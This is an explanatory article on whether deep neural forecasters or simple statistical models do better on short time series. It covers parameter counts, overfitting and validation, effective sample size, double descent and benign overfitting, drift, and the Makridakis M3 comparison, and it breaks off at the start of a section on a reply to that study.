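# Deep and Shallow Forecasting Models on Scarce Data, and How Validation Can Hide Overfitting

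## What do "deep", "shallow" and "scarce" mean in forecasting?

Time series forecasting means predicting future values of a quantity, such as a town's hourly electricity demand or a shop's monthly sales, from its past values. Classical methods fit a handful of parameters, or adjustable numbers, to each series, while current neural networks have thousands or millions. Whether the larger models predict better depends partly on how much data they can learn from, and many real records are short, such as those from a sensor installed in spring that has not yet recorded a winter. A short record also makes it harder to find out which model is better, because checking a model uses some of the few data points it needs for training.

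A shallow model is a forecaster with few fitted parameters or a simple form. A deep model is a neural network with several layers or with a recurrent state, a memory that the network updates at each time step. This distinction is different from the one between "statistical" and "machine learning" models, which is also common in the literature. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, concede that the statistical/machine learning distinction is "often a bit artificial". Their machine learning group includes a penalised linear regression and no neural network, so a result about "machine learning" is not necessarily about deep models.

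### From one series to many rows

A forecasting model takes a look-back window of L past values and predicts the next H values, where H is the horizon. To get training examples from a single series, researchers slide this window along it, usually one step at a time, and record an input and a target at each position. For example, with L = 3 and H = 1, the series 5, 7, 6, 8, 9, 7 gives the inputs (5, 7, 6) with target 8, (7, 6, 8) with target 9, and (6, 8, 9) with target 7. With one-step moves, a series of T points gives T − L − H + 1 pairs, which become the rows of a regression problem.

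*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes this as the standard procedure for long-horizon forecasters. Almost all the models in the survey predict the H future values in one pass. The older alternative predicts one step at a time, feeding each prediction back in as if it were an observation, which lets errors build up.

### The main families of models

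The persistence forecast repeats the last observed value, ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ, where m is the length of the cycle (24 for hourly data with a daily pattern) and h is at most m. Both serve as baselines and have no parameters to fit.

Exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average of past values in which the weights shrink with age. In its simplest form the next forecast is

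fₜ₊₁ = αyₜ + (1 − α)fₜ

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the persistence forecast. The forecaster has to estimate only α and the first forecast f₁. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, trace the method to 1944 and still call it "a tough benchmark". The Holt-Winters version adds a trend and a seasonal pattern.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models start from the autoregression, in which each value is a linear combination of the p values before it plus noise:

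yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

The moving-average part adds weights on the last q errors. The "integrated" part means that the forecaster first removes a trend by replacing the series with its step-to-step changes d times.

Linear regression on lags has the same form as the autoregression, with the window's values as ordinary regression inputs. To forecast more than one step ahead, it can use a separate equation for each future step.

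Boosted trees take the same table of lagged values. A decision tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions ("was demand 24 hours ago above 300?") and gives every row in a group the same prediction. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. The combined model can fit nonlinear relationships, unlike a linear model. But its predictions level off once the inputs exceed the largest values in the training data, so forecasters usually remove any trend first.

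An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the window one value at a time and carries a hidden state from step to step. Three gates, which are small layers with outputs between 0 and 1, control how much old memory the network keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it passes on to the output.

A Transformer takes in the whole window at once. It turns each value, or each short run of values, into a vector. An operation called attention then replaces each vector with a weighted average of all of them, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. Informer, Autoformer and PatchTST are Transformer forecasters often compared with simpler models.

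### How large the models are

An autoregression on 10 lags, the number that Cerqueira and colleagues used, has 11 coefficients, made up of 10 weights and a constant. An LSTM has four times as many parameters as a plain recurrent network of the same width because its three gates and the layer that proposes new memory content each have their own weights, as Packt's *Parameters in an LSTM* explains. With 64 units and a single input, each of these four layers has 64 weights on the input, 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights on the previous hidden state, and 64 constants. That is 4,224 parameters per layer and 16,896 in all four. An output layer that turns the 64 hidden values into one forecast adds 64 weights and a constant, for a total of 16,961. The same calculation for 20 units, without the output layer, gives 1,760, which matches the number that the Keras software library prints in *Number of Parameters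 in Keras LSTM* (2019).

| Forecaster | What the forecaster fits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence, seasonal naive | nothing | 0 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | α and the first forecast | 2 |
| Autoregression, 10 lags | 10 weights, 1 constant | 11 |
| Holt-Winters, hourly data with a daily cycle | 3 smoothing weights, starting level and slope, 23 free seasonal values | 28 |
| Boosted trees, 100 trees with 8 leaves | 700 splits (a variable and a threshold each), 800 leaf values | 2,200 |
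| Linear regression from 168 past values to 24 future ones | 168 × 24 weights, 24 constants | 4,056 |
| LSTM, 1 input, 64 units, 1 output | four layers of 4,224, output layer of 65 | 16,961 |
| One Transformer layer of width 64 (inner layer 256) | attention 16,640, inner layers 33,088, scaling 256 | 49,984 |

Even a small LSTM has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the autoregression, and a working Transformer stacks several layers. Foundation models, pretrained on many other series, are far larger. Ait Yahia and colleagues report 20 million to 710 million parameters for the Chronos family.

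A model's parameter count does not measure its depth. A linear regression from 720 past values to 720 future ones has 519,120 parameters, thirty times as many as the LSTM, but it is a single linear map. The LSTM reuses the same weights at every time step, so its parameter count does not grow with the length of the window.

### Why rows overstate the data

Suppose a meter has recorded electricity demand every hour for 90 days, which gives 2,160 points. With a look-back window of one week (L = 168) and a horizon of one day (H = 24), the sliding window produces 2,160 − 168 − 24 + 1 = 1,969 pairs. This count makes the data set look larger than it is, because each pair spans 192 hours and neighbouring pairs share 191 of them. A measurement from the middle of the record appears in 192 different pairs, 168 times as an input and 24 times as a target. Only 11 pairs fit into the record without overlapping.

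Cutting a series into windows that share observations makes the windows dependent, even if the observations are independent noise, as *Overlapping window tests for correlation and trend* (2026) points out. Electricity demand adds more dependence, since a hot day tends to follow a hot day.

Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured the effect in a neighbouring task, the recognition of physical activities from wearable motion sensors. They compared two classifiers on test windows that did not overlap and then on windows that overlapped by 75 percent. The overlap gave almost four times as many windows, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information about which classifier was more accurate, measured as the inverse of the variance of the estimated difference. In simulations with two equally good classifiers, a test that treated the overlapping windows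 as independent found a difference 16.9 percent of the time, instead of the correct 5 percent. For the 90-day record, 11 is therefore probably too low a count, and 1,969 is much too high. The discount varied between the two data sets and concerns the testing of classifiers, so it does not carry over to forecasting as a fixed rate.

How much the row count overstates the amount of data also depends on what the model has to learn. The record contains about two thousand examples of how one hour relates to the next, but only 90 daily cycles and fewer than 13 examples of how weekdays differ from weekends. It covers less than a year, so a model cannot learn from it how demand changes over a full year. Recording every minute would multiply the rows by 60, but the record would still cover the same 90 days.

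Data is scarce, in this sense, when it covers too few independent cycles of the pattern the forecast relies on, however many rows it has. The monthly series from the M3 competition that Cerqueira and colleagues discuss have between 66 and 144 observations, or 5.5 to 12 years. ETTh1, an hourly series from an electricity transformer and a standard benchmark for deep models, has 17,420 observations, more than a hundred times as many as the longest of those monthly series. But researchers conventionally train on its first 12 months, which cover only one yearly cycle.

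Fitting a model requires a minimum number of observations. Ordinary least squares needs more observations than parameters. Holt-Winters smoothing for monthly data has 16 quantities to estimate, by the count in the table above, and the textbook chapter *5 Know your time series* gives 17 months as its minimum history. That figure comes from Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), who warn in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* that meeting the minimum does not ensure adequate estimates, because noisier data need more observations and no simple rule says how many. In *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on the blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman tested an automatic ARIMA routine that penalises every extra parameter. He ran it on 144 competition series with fewer than 20 observations each, and it chose no parameters for 32 of them, one parameter for 95, and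 never more than three.

### Overfitting and the three data sets

A model overfits when it fits accidents of the training data that do not recur. Its error is then lower on the training data than on new data, sometimes much lower. In the extreme case, a regression with as many coefficients as independent rows reproduces every training value exactly, including the noise. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the fit of a linear regression improves with each added input, even when the additions lead to overfitting. Statisticians analyse the problem as a balance between bias, the error from too rigid a form, and variance, the error from following one sample too closely.

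Because the training error is such a poor guide, forecasters hold data back. They cut the series, in time order, into three parts:

- They fit the parameters on the training set.
- They use the validation set to choose settings such as the window length or the number of LSTM units, to decide when to stop training, and to pick one model among several.
- They use the test set once, after all those choices, to estimate the error on new data.

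The third part, the test set, is needed because validation data used to choose a model can no longer give an unbiased estimate of its error. If a researcher tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the lowest validation error, that error is low partly by luck. The test error avoids this bias as long as no choice depended on it and no information leaked between the parts, for example through overlapping windows.

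Splitting a short record leaves very little data in each part. A 60/20/20 split of the 90 days leaves 54 days for training, 18 for validation and 18 for testing. Eighteen days of hourly data are 432 rows and contain two or three weekends.

### Measures of error

Let e be a forecast error, the observed value minus the forecast, and let the test set contain N of them. The mean absolute error and the root mean squared error are

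MAE = (1/N) Σ|eᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σeᵢ²]

RMSE gives large misses more weight than MAE does because it squares the errors. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of about 2.6. Both measures are in the units of the series, so an error in megawatts is not comparable with one in degrees. On the standard benchmarks, researchers therefore rescale each series with the mean and standard deviation of its training part before computing the error.

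Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced another solution, the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = MAE / Q, where Q = [1/(n − m)] Σ|yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|

The sum in Q runs over the n training values from t = m + 1 onwards. Q is the average error of a naive forecast on the training data. This is the persistence forecast if m = 1, and the seasonal naive forecast if m is the length of the cycle. Hyndman and Koehler preferred to divide by an average because dividing each error by the baseline's error at the same moment gives ratios with an undefined mean and infinite variance. A MASE of 0.75 means that the forecasts' average error was three quarters of Q. If m = 1, Q measures one-step changes, so a MASE above 1 for forecasts 24 hours ahead does not show that persistence would have done better over the same 24 hours.

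Skill makes that comparison directly, on the same test points:

skill = 1 − (error of the model / error of the baseline)

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 when the model and the baseline have equal error, and negative when the baseline is better. A model with an RMSE of 8 against a baseline's 10 has a skill of 0.2. The same forecasts have a skill of 0.36 if the error is the mean squared error, so a skill score is hard to interpret without knowing the error measure. The baseline matters at least as much. For electricity demand 12 hours ahead, persistence uses demand at midnight as the forecast for noon, and almost any model will show a high skill against it. The same model may have a negative skill against the seasonal naive forecast.

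### How many errors a test set is worth

A mean test error is itself an estimate, and errors tend to come in runs. A model that underestimates demand in a heatwave will usually do so for several days. The simplest description of such runs is the first-order autoregression, AR(1), in which the correlation between two values τ steps apart is φ to the power τ. If each of n values has variance σ², the variance of their mean is

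(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ(1 − τ/n)φ^τ], with τ running from 1 to n − 1

For independent values the bracket equals 1. For a long AR(1) series it approaches (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The mean is then as uncertain as the mean of

n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent values, and this number is the effective sample size. A year of daily errors with φ = 0.9 gives 365 × 0.1/1.9, or about 19. The standard error of the mean is more than four times what the usual formula for 365 independent values would give. Real data can be as persistent as this: in the course notes *Accounting for Autocorrelation*, 160 seasonal averages of atmospheric temperature, with a correlation of 0.91 from one to the next, count as 7.

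The φ in the formula is that of the series being averaged. For a mean absolute error, this is the series of absolute errors, and for a comparison of two models, it is the series of differences between their errors. Both are often less persistent than the original data. A forecaster also has to estimate φ, and a short test set gives a poor estimate. In simulations, Zwiers and von Storch (1993), in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, found that tests using an estimated effective sample size too often find differences that don't exist. The problem becomes small only when the true effective sample size is above roughly 30, so it still matters at 19.

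Zwiers and von Storch also stress that the effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. The formula above applies to an average, such as a mean test error, but not to every regression coefficient. *Equivalent sample sizes in time series regressions* proposes a separate adjustment for regression parameters. Persistence reduces the effective sample size of a year of errors to 19 when estimating an average, but it makes φ, the link between one day and the next, easier to estimate. In large samples, the least-squares estimate of φ has a standard error of about √[(1 − φ²)/n]. With n = 365, that is 0.052 when successive days are unrelated and 0.023 when φ = 0.9.

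## Why might a model with few parameters win?

A model's parameters depend on the stretch of data that the forecaster happened to record. Another stretch of the same length would have given somewhat different parameters and therefore different forecasts. On average over such possible training sets, the squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + σ²

The bias is the difference between the model's average forecast and the best possible forecast from the same inputs. The variance measures how much the forecasts vary around their average from one training set to the next. The last part, σ², is the variance of the noise, which no model can predict.

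Adding parameters to a model usually reduces its bias and increases its variance. More data reduces the variance but cannot remove the bias of a model that is too rigid. On a short series, the variance of a large model can outweigh the bias of a small one, so the small model can win even if its form is wrong.

### What each parameter costs

For least squares, the variance has an exact formula under simple assumptions. Suppose that the target is a linear function of p predictors plus noise, that the predictors are independent standard Gaussian variables, and that the n rows are independent of each other. For a given table of predictors X, the errors in the estimated coefficients have the covariance matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The predictors have unit variance and no correlation, so the extra squared error of a forecast is just the sum of the squared coefficient errors. Its average over random tables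 is

excess error = σ²p / (n − p − 1), for p ≤ n − 2

With n = 100 rows and 5 predictors, estimation adds 5/94 of the noise variance, or about 5 percent, to the prediction error. With 50 predictors it adds 50/49, or about 102 percent, which roughly doubles the error. With 90 predictors it adds ten times the noise variance, and with 99 the added error is infinite.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give a version of this formula for a model that leaves out some relevant predictors. If the omitted predictors contribute a variance of sσ² to the target, the total expected error is

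σ²(1 + s)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

The omitted signal does harm twice, because the model cannot predict it and because it acts as additional noise while the forecaster estimates the other coefficients. Even so, leaving predictors out can pay. Let the true relation have 50 predictors, and let a small model use only 5 of them and miss a signal of 0.2σ². The expected errors, in units of σ², are:

| Rows | 5 predictors, some signal omitted | All 50 predictors |
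|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.31 | 6.56 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 2.02 |
| 276 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 1.05 |

The small model is wrong at every sample size, and it is still the better forecaster until n = 276. In general, a small model with p predictors and a correct one with P predictors tie at

n = P + 1 + (P − p)/s

If the omitted signal is as strong as the noise (s = 1), the correct model catches up at 96 rows. If s = 0.05, it needs 951 rows. A small model therefore stays ahead for more rows when the structure it misses is weak. Learning curves measure how long a real series must be for flexible models to catch up.

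### Ways of restricting a large model

The formula above applies to least squares with unrestricted coefficients. Neural networks are restricted in several ways, so the number of parameters can be a poor guide to the variance.

Ridge regression adds a penalty, z times the sum of the squared coefficients, to the mean squared training error. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. Applied to the weights of a network, it goes by the name of weight decay. Its effect on capacity can be expressed as effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly the fitted values respond to the observed ones. For ridge regression with an unpenalised constant, they are

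1 + Σ dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + z)

where dⱼ² is the variance of the training inputs along their j-th principal direction. With z = 1, a direction with variance 1 counts as half a parameter, and a direction with variance 0.01 as about a hundredth. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, fitted ridge regressions with 12,000 coefficients to windows of only 12 months of stock market data. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the median model had 2.49 effective degrees of freedom.

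Early stopping has a similar effect. Network training changes the weights in small steps, and Ait Yahia and colleagues describe the usual practice of keeping the version with the lowest validation error. In a linear regression that starts from zero, t steps of gradient descent with step size η cover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηd²)ᵗ of the distance to the least-squares solution along a direction of variance d². With η = 0.1, a hundred steps cover almost the whole distance for d² = 1, but only about 10 percent for d² = 0.01. Stopping then leaves the low-variance directions nearly unfitted. However, a short record also means a short validation set, so the choice of stopping point is noisy.

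Weight sharing, such as the LSTM's across time steps, reduces the number of separate weights a model must learn. Many long-horizon forecasters also apply one function to every channel, meaning every sensor or customer in the data set, so each channel serves as extra training data for the same parameters. The Electricity benchmark has 321 channels, but they provide less than 321 times as much information as one channel, since customers respond to the same weather and holidays. Period folding is a stricter form of weight sharing, in which all hours of the day use one set of weights.

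A model can also have extra parameters that add no capacity. DLinear, a linear forecaster, splits the input window into a trend and a remainder and gives each its own weight matrix. Ait Yahia and colleagues point out that this doubles the parameter count, to 1,038,240 when forecasting 720 values from the previous 720, even though a single matrix could produce all the same forecasts.

Averaging ten networks trained on the same data with different seeds also takes ten times as many parameters as using one, yet it lowers the variance. If a single network's variance is v₁ + v₂, where v₁ comes from the training data and v₂ comes from the random starting weights and the order of the examples, the average of m such networks has a variance of v₁ + v₂/m. Averaging does not reduce v₁, which may be the larger part on a short series.

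### Double descent

Least squares predicts new data poorly when the number of predictors, p, is close to the number of rows, n. When p exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, and the result depends on which one the method selects. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. As p grows past n, this solution's error on new data often falls again, a pattern researchers call double descent.

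Belkin and colleagues derive the second descent exactly for Gaussian predictors. For p ≥ n + 2, the error is

B(1 − n/p) + (sσ² + σ²)(1 + n/(p − n − 1))

where B is the variance that the included predictors contribute. The second factor shrinks towards 1 as p grows, because the noise spreads over more and more coefficients. In one of their examples there are 100 predictors with a total signal variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.04, and 40 rows. If the forecaster adds predictors in random order, the expected error is 1.04 with none of them, about 1.72 with 20, infinite near 40, and 0.67 with all 100. The largest model is the best.

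This result depends on adding the predictors in random order. Belkin and colleagues also consider a forecaster who adds the most useful predictors first, where the squared coefficient of the jth predictor falls as 1/j². By their formula, the error is lowest with 14 predictors, at about 0.12, while the model with all 100 stays at 0.67. Forecasters of a seasonal series usually have some idea which inputs are most useful, since these tend to be the latest values and those from one cycle ago. That favours a small model with well-chosen lags.

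Some researchers also doubt that the second descent reflects growing complexity. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined the experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression that had made the phenomenon well known. In the tree experiment, the original researchers had enlarged a single tree until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging several trees. The error peaked where they switched methods, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. For linear regression, Curth and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to least squares on n combinations of the predictors, constructed without using the targets, so the number of fitted dimensions stays at n once p exceeds n. When they plotted the error against the effective number of parameters used on new inputs, the U-shaped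 curve returned.

*The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) finds that double descent disappears in optimally regularised models. A forecaster who tunes the regularisation penalty well therefore has little reason to worry about the error peak at p = n, but tuning it well is difficult on a short series.

### When overfitting is harmless

Some models fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determined when this can happen for the minimum-norm solution. They order the directions of the predictor space by variance and separate the first k strong directions from a long tail of weak ones. Up to constants, the noise adds

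σ²(k/n + n/R)

to the error, where R = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is the effective rank of the tail and the λᵢ are the variances of its directions. If the tail consists of m equally weak directions, R = m. With n = 1,000 rows, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, both terms equal 0.01. The model still absorbs all the noise in the training targets, but spreads it over directions that hardly affect a new forecast. The true signal must also survive the fit, which requires the sum of all the variances to be small compared with n times the largest one.

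The proof assumes independent rows from a fixed distribution, and predictors whose principal components are independent and have no heavy tails. It also requires far more predictor directions than rows. A linear regression on the last 168 hours doesn't meet this last condition for the 90-day electricity record described earlier, because it has only 168 predictors for 1,969 rows. Such a model cannot fit the data perfectly, and its variance grows with the number of parameters relative to the number of rows, as in classical regression.

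*Benign Overfitting in Time Series Linear Model with Over-Parameterization* (Nakakita and Imaizumi, 2022) extends the theory to dependent rows. If all the predictors have the same pattern of correlation over time, dependence leaves the bound on the bias unchanged but multiplies the bound on the variance by a factor that reflects how the noise's correlation over time compares with the predictors'. If the patterns differ, the error can still shrink at the same rate as with independent data when the dependence is short-lived, but long-lasting dependence can slow it down.

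Benign overfitting can therefore occur in dependent data, but the theorem does not cover ordinary forecasting from lagged values. It assumes that the noise is independent of the whole predictor series. In an autoregression, today's noise is part of today's value, which is one of tomorrow's predictors. The theorem also assumes a stationary process, one whose statistical properties stay constant, and a test point independent of the training data. Nakakita and Imaizumi justify the independent test point as an approximation for a point far in the future, but most forecasts concern the next few steps.

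Guo and colleagues tested the idea on real stock market data. They transformed 15 monthly predictors into 12,000 random features, each the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum of the predictors. This is equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. They fitted the model to the latest 12 months, forecast the next month's return, averaged over 100 seeds, and repeated this for every month from 1931 to 2020. The error showed double descent, as the theory predicts. It peaked when the number of features equalled the number of months, then fell as more features were added. But the unpenalised model's squared error was still about 1 percent higher than that of a simple 12-month average.

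Their explanation is that the second descent can occur without any signal. If every true coefficient is zero and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, the excess error of the minimum-norm solution is about σ²/(p/n − 1). With a thousand features per month, this is about a thousandth of the noise variance, because the forecast has shrunk almost to the average return. A falling error curve is therefore weak evidence that a large model has learned something, unless it also falls below a simple baseline. The study concerns monthly stock returns, which are close to unpredictable, so it doesn't show that large models would fail on electricity demand, where the signal is strong.

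### What dependence changes

If an autoregression has the right form, its one-step errors are uncorrelated, and in large samples the excess error is about σ²p/n, the same as for independent rows, even though its rows are dependent. Each parameter adds more excess error when the errors are correlated as well as the predictors. Suppose that a predictor and the errors are two separate AR(1) series, each with a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. The variance of the estimated coefficient is then about (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or 9.5 times, what it would be with independent errors, so a thousand rows give about as precise an estimate as roughly a hundred rows with independent errors.

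Correlated errors are normal in forecasting several steps ahead. A surprise at noon affects every 24-hour forecast made during the previous day, so neighbouring rows have overlapping errors even if the model is correct. Omitted variables, such as a holiday or a heatwave, also make errors correlated. These correlations move the crossing points calculated above to longer series.

### Large models that lose without overfitting

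Variance is only one possible reason why a linear model might beat a Transformer. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a gap that variance can't explain, because it remains even with the best possible parameters. The paper studies linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax step that turns scores into weights, on data from an autoregression on p lags. It proves that one such layer, predicting the next value from n past values, has a strictly higher expected error than the best linear predictor. For Gaussian data, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n as n grows.

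This kind of attention has a larger error than a linear model because it multiplies the last p values by averages of products computed over the whole window, and with a finite window these averages fluctuate at random. Additional layers reduce the gap but cannot bring the attention model's error below the linear model's. In experiments on synthetic series of 50,000 points, the attention model came closer to least squares with longer windows and more layers but never beat it.

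More training data would not close this gap, so overfitting is not the cause. The result is also narrow. No model can beat the correct linear predictor on data from a linear process with Gaussian noise, so the only open question was whether attention could match it. The proof leaves out softmax and the feedforward layers of a real Transformer, and it does not cover nonlinear series.

Standard forecasting benchmarks may not require much model capacity. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained a version of the Transformer PatchTST with a single narrow layer and found its accuracy broadly comparable to published results for deeper versions on eight benchmarks. He then replaced the activity inside its feedforward layer with reconstructions from a second network. Making that network's set of features eight times larger changed the forecasting error by only 0.214 percent on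 average, so there was little sign of a rich internal representation. If a task needs little capacity, a linear model has little bias on it, and a larger model can at best match it. Yıldırım used one seed per configuration and did not shorten the training data, so the study provides evidence about the bias of small models rather than the variance of large ones.

In *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need*, Sun, Wu and Boning (2025) found that a plain feedforward network had the lowest error in 19 of 28 comparisons with two more elaborate models, DUET and iTransformer. They argue that complex models overfit because the data sets are limited, but their results only partly support this explanation. DUET was much larger than the plain network and performed about as well, while iTransformer was usually smaller and performed considerably worse. On the Traffic data, the version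 of their network that treats each series separately slightly underfitted, and the version that combines the series overfitted. A model's structure evidently mattered at least as much as its size. The comparison also used test data to choose each model's look-back window, so small differences between the models deserve little weight.

### Fitting noise and learning a relation that changes

A model can fail on new data, even if it did not fit noise, because the relations it learned can change. Suppose an electricity supplier introduces a cheap night tariff just after the training period ends. A model that had correctly learned that demand falls at night will now forecast too little night-time demand. This error is not overfitting, since the relation was real during the training period.

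Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, separate the two failures in one formula. Let β be the coefficients during training and β′ those during the test. For a linear model that omits nothing, with independent rows and uncorrelated predictors of equal variance, the excess error in large samples approaches

σ²c/(1 − c) + ‖β − β′‖², where c = p/n < 1

The first term is the error from fitting noise, which falls with more rows or fewer parameters. The second is the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients, and it contains neither n nor p. If σ² = 1 and the squared changes add up to 0.5, a model with 5 predictors and 100 rows has an excess error of about 0.55. With 10,000 rows from the old regime, the excess is still about 0.5.

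Using fewer parameters therefore remedies the fitting of noise, but it does not in general remedy the error that arises when a relation changes between training and test. A smaller model avoids that error only if it happens to leave out the predictor whose coefficient changes. Let that coefficient be b > 0 in training and b′ in the test. Apart from estimation error, keeping the predictor adds (b − b′)² to the test error and dropping it adds b′², so dropping it is better only if b′ is less than b/2, which includes a change of sign. Shrinking all the coefficients involves a similar trade-off. In the formula for p > n, the minimum-norm solution reduces the drift term to a fraction n/p of its size, but it also loses a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal that still holds.

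Small models have an indirect advantage when a process changes gradually, because they can learn from a shorter, more recent span of data. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove an upper bound on the error with three terms: one for a model form that is too simple, one for estimation, and one for the largest difference between the current distribution and any in the training window. Lengthening the window reduces the estimation term but tends to increase the term for differences between distributions.

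They work out an example in which the target is a straight line plus a curved part of size γ, and the slope of the line changes by η at each step. Constants aside, the bound for a linear model trained on the last k points is γ² + 1/k + kη. The best window is about η^(−1/2) points long and gives a bound of order γ² + η^(1/2). A flexible model can capture the curve, so γ² drops out, but it learns more slowly, and its bound is k^(−2/3) + kη. Its best window is about η^(−3/5) points long and gives a bound of order η^(2/5). With η = 0.0001, the linear model would use about 100 points and the flexible one about 250, and the linear model's bound is smaller if γ is below roughly 0.12.

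Capponi and colleagues see a similar pattern in the returns of 17 US industry portfolios between 1990 and 2016. During the three recessions in that period, a ridge regression trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the full history in more than half of the industries. That comparison changes both the model and the window, but a forest trained on 64 months also beat a forest trained on the full history in at least half of the industries in years including 1994, 1996 and 2003. The theory assumes independent data, so the formulas are a guide to the direction of the effect but do not give a window length for a real series.

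No choice of model or window helps with a change that begins after the last training point. Capponi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method loses accuracy in proportion to the difference between the training distributions and the current one.

If the record is long enough, forecasters can distinguish the two failures by testing the model on blocks of data held back from within the training period. A model that fits noise does badly on these blocks, as it does on any fresh data, while a model that learned a relation that later changed does well on them but badly on data from after the training period.

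## How long must a series be before flexible models catch up?

The crossing-point formula for linear models depends on the strength of the signal that the small model omits, which a forecaster rarely knows. Researchers can instead train the same models on increasing amounts of data, plot each model's forecast error as a learning curve, and look for the length at which two curves cross. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares drew such curves in 2019 in response to a study in which simple statistical methods had beaten machine learning. Most machine learning methods are flexible, meaning they can fit nonlinear relations, but only some are neural networks.

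### The case for simple methods

The data for the original study came from M3, the third of the M competitions, a series of public forecasting contests led by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. M3 had 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics, and its results appeared in 2000. The most accurate method was Theta, which averages a straight-line trend and an exponentially smoothed forecast. Its average error was 13.0 percent, against 14.1 percent for an automated neural network and 15.5 percent for Naive 2, a persistence forecast adjusted for the season. These figures are symmetric mean absolute percentage errors (sMAPE), the average of

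200 × |observed − forecast| / (|observed| + |forecast|)

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, went back to 1,045 of the monthly M3 series with newer methods. They held back the last 18 months of each series and trained on the rest, which was between 81 and 126 months. Cerqueira and colleagues put the average length of the series at about 118 observations. Makridakis and his co-authors fitted a separate model to every series, so no network could learn from more than one. These were the errors one month ahead:

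| Method | Kind | sMAPE (%) | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS (automatic choice of exponential smoothing model) | statistical | 7.12 | 0.47 |
| ARIMA | statistical | 7.19 | 0.47 |
| Exponential smoothing, damped trend | statistical | 7.19 | 0.48 |
| Average of three smoothing methods | statistical | 7.20 | 0.48 |
| Theta | statistical | 7.23 | 0.48 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | statistical | 7.25 | 0.49 |
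| Exponential smoothing, linear trend (Holt) | statistical | 7.32 | 0.48 |
| Bayesian neural network | machine learning | 8.17 | 0.53 |
| Feedforward network, one hidden layer | machine learning | 8.39 | 0.55 |
| Naive 2 | statistical | 8.58 | 0.56 |
| Support vector regression | machine learning | 8.88 | 0.61 |
| Gaussian process | machine learning | 9.14 | 0.62 |
| Simple recurrent network | machine learning | 9.48 | 0.54 |
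| Kernel regression | machine learning | 9.49 | 0.67 |
| Radial basis function network | machine learning | 9.57 | 0.71 |
| Single regression tree | machine learning | 10.28 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | machine learning | 11.49 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | machine learning | 11.67 | 0.72 |

Every statistical method except Naive 2 beat every machine learning method on both sMAPE and MASE. Naive 2 had a lower sMAPE than eight of the ten machine learning methods. The simple recurrent network was worse than Naive 2 by sMAPE but slightly better by MASE.

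For forecasts up to 18 months ahead, the researchers kept only the two best networks. Theta had an average sMAPE of 10.89 percent, compared with 12.09 for the Bayesian network and 12.29 for the feedforward network. The gap nearly closed when measured by MASE, with ARIMA at 0.89, the Bayesian network at 0.93 and Holt's method at 0.94.

The networks were small, but they had many parameters for the amount of data. The feedforward network read up to five past months and had 2N + 1 hidden units for N inputs. With five inputs, it had 78 parameters, including constants, while the series had between 76 and 121 training rows. The LSTM had six units and at least 199 parameters, more than the number of rows. It fitted the training data better than ARIMA, with an error of 1.84 against 2.59 on the study's measure of fit, but forecast much worse, as an overfitted model would. Overfitting does not explain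 every failure, though, because nearest neighbours had the worst fit of the machine learning methods and nearly the worst forecasts.

The researchers chose the preprocessing, such as removing the trend or the seasonal pattern, using the feedforward network's error on the test months. This design flaw favoured the networks, but even the feedforward network's best sMAPE under any option, 7.96 percent, was worse than Holt's 7.32. The other machine learning methods had to use the option chosen for this network, which may not have suited them.

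Makridakis and colleagues named the length of the series as a possible cause. They wrote that business series are short compared with those in fields such as energy, and that proper training on short series may be difficult or even impossible. They did not test this explanation by varying the length.

### The reply: more data, different ranking

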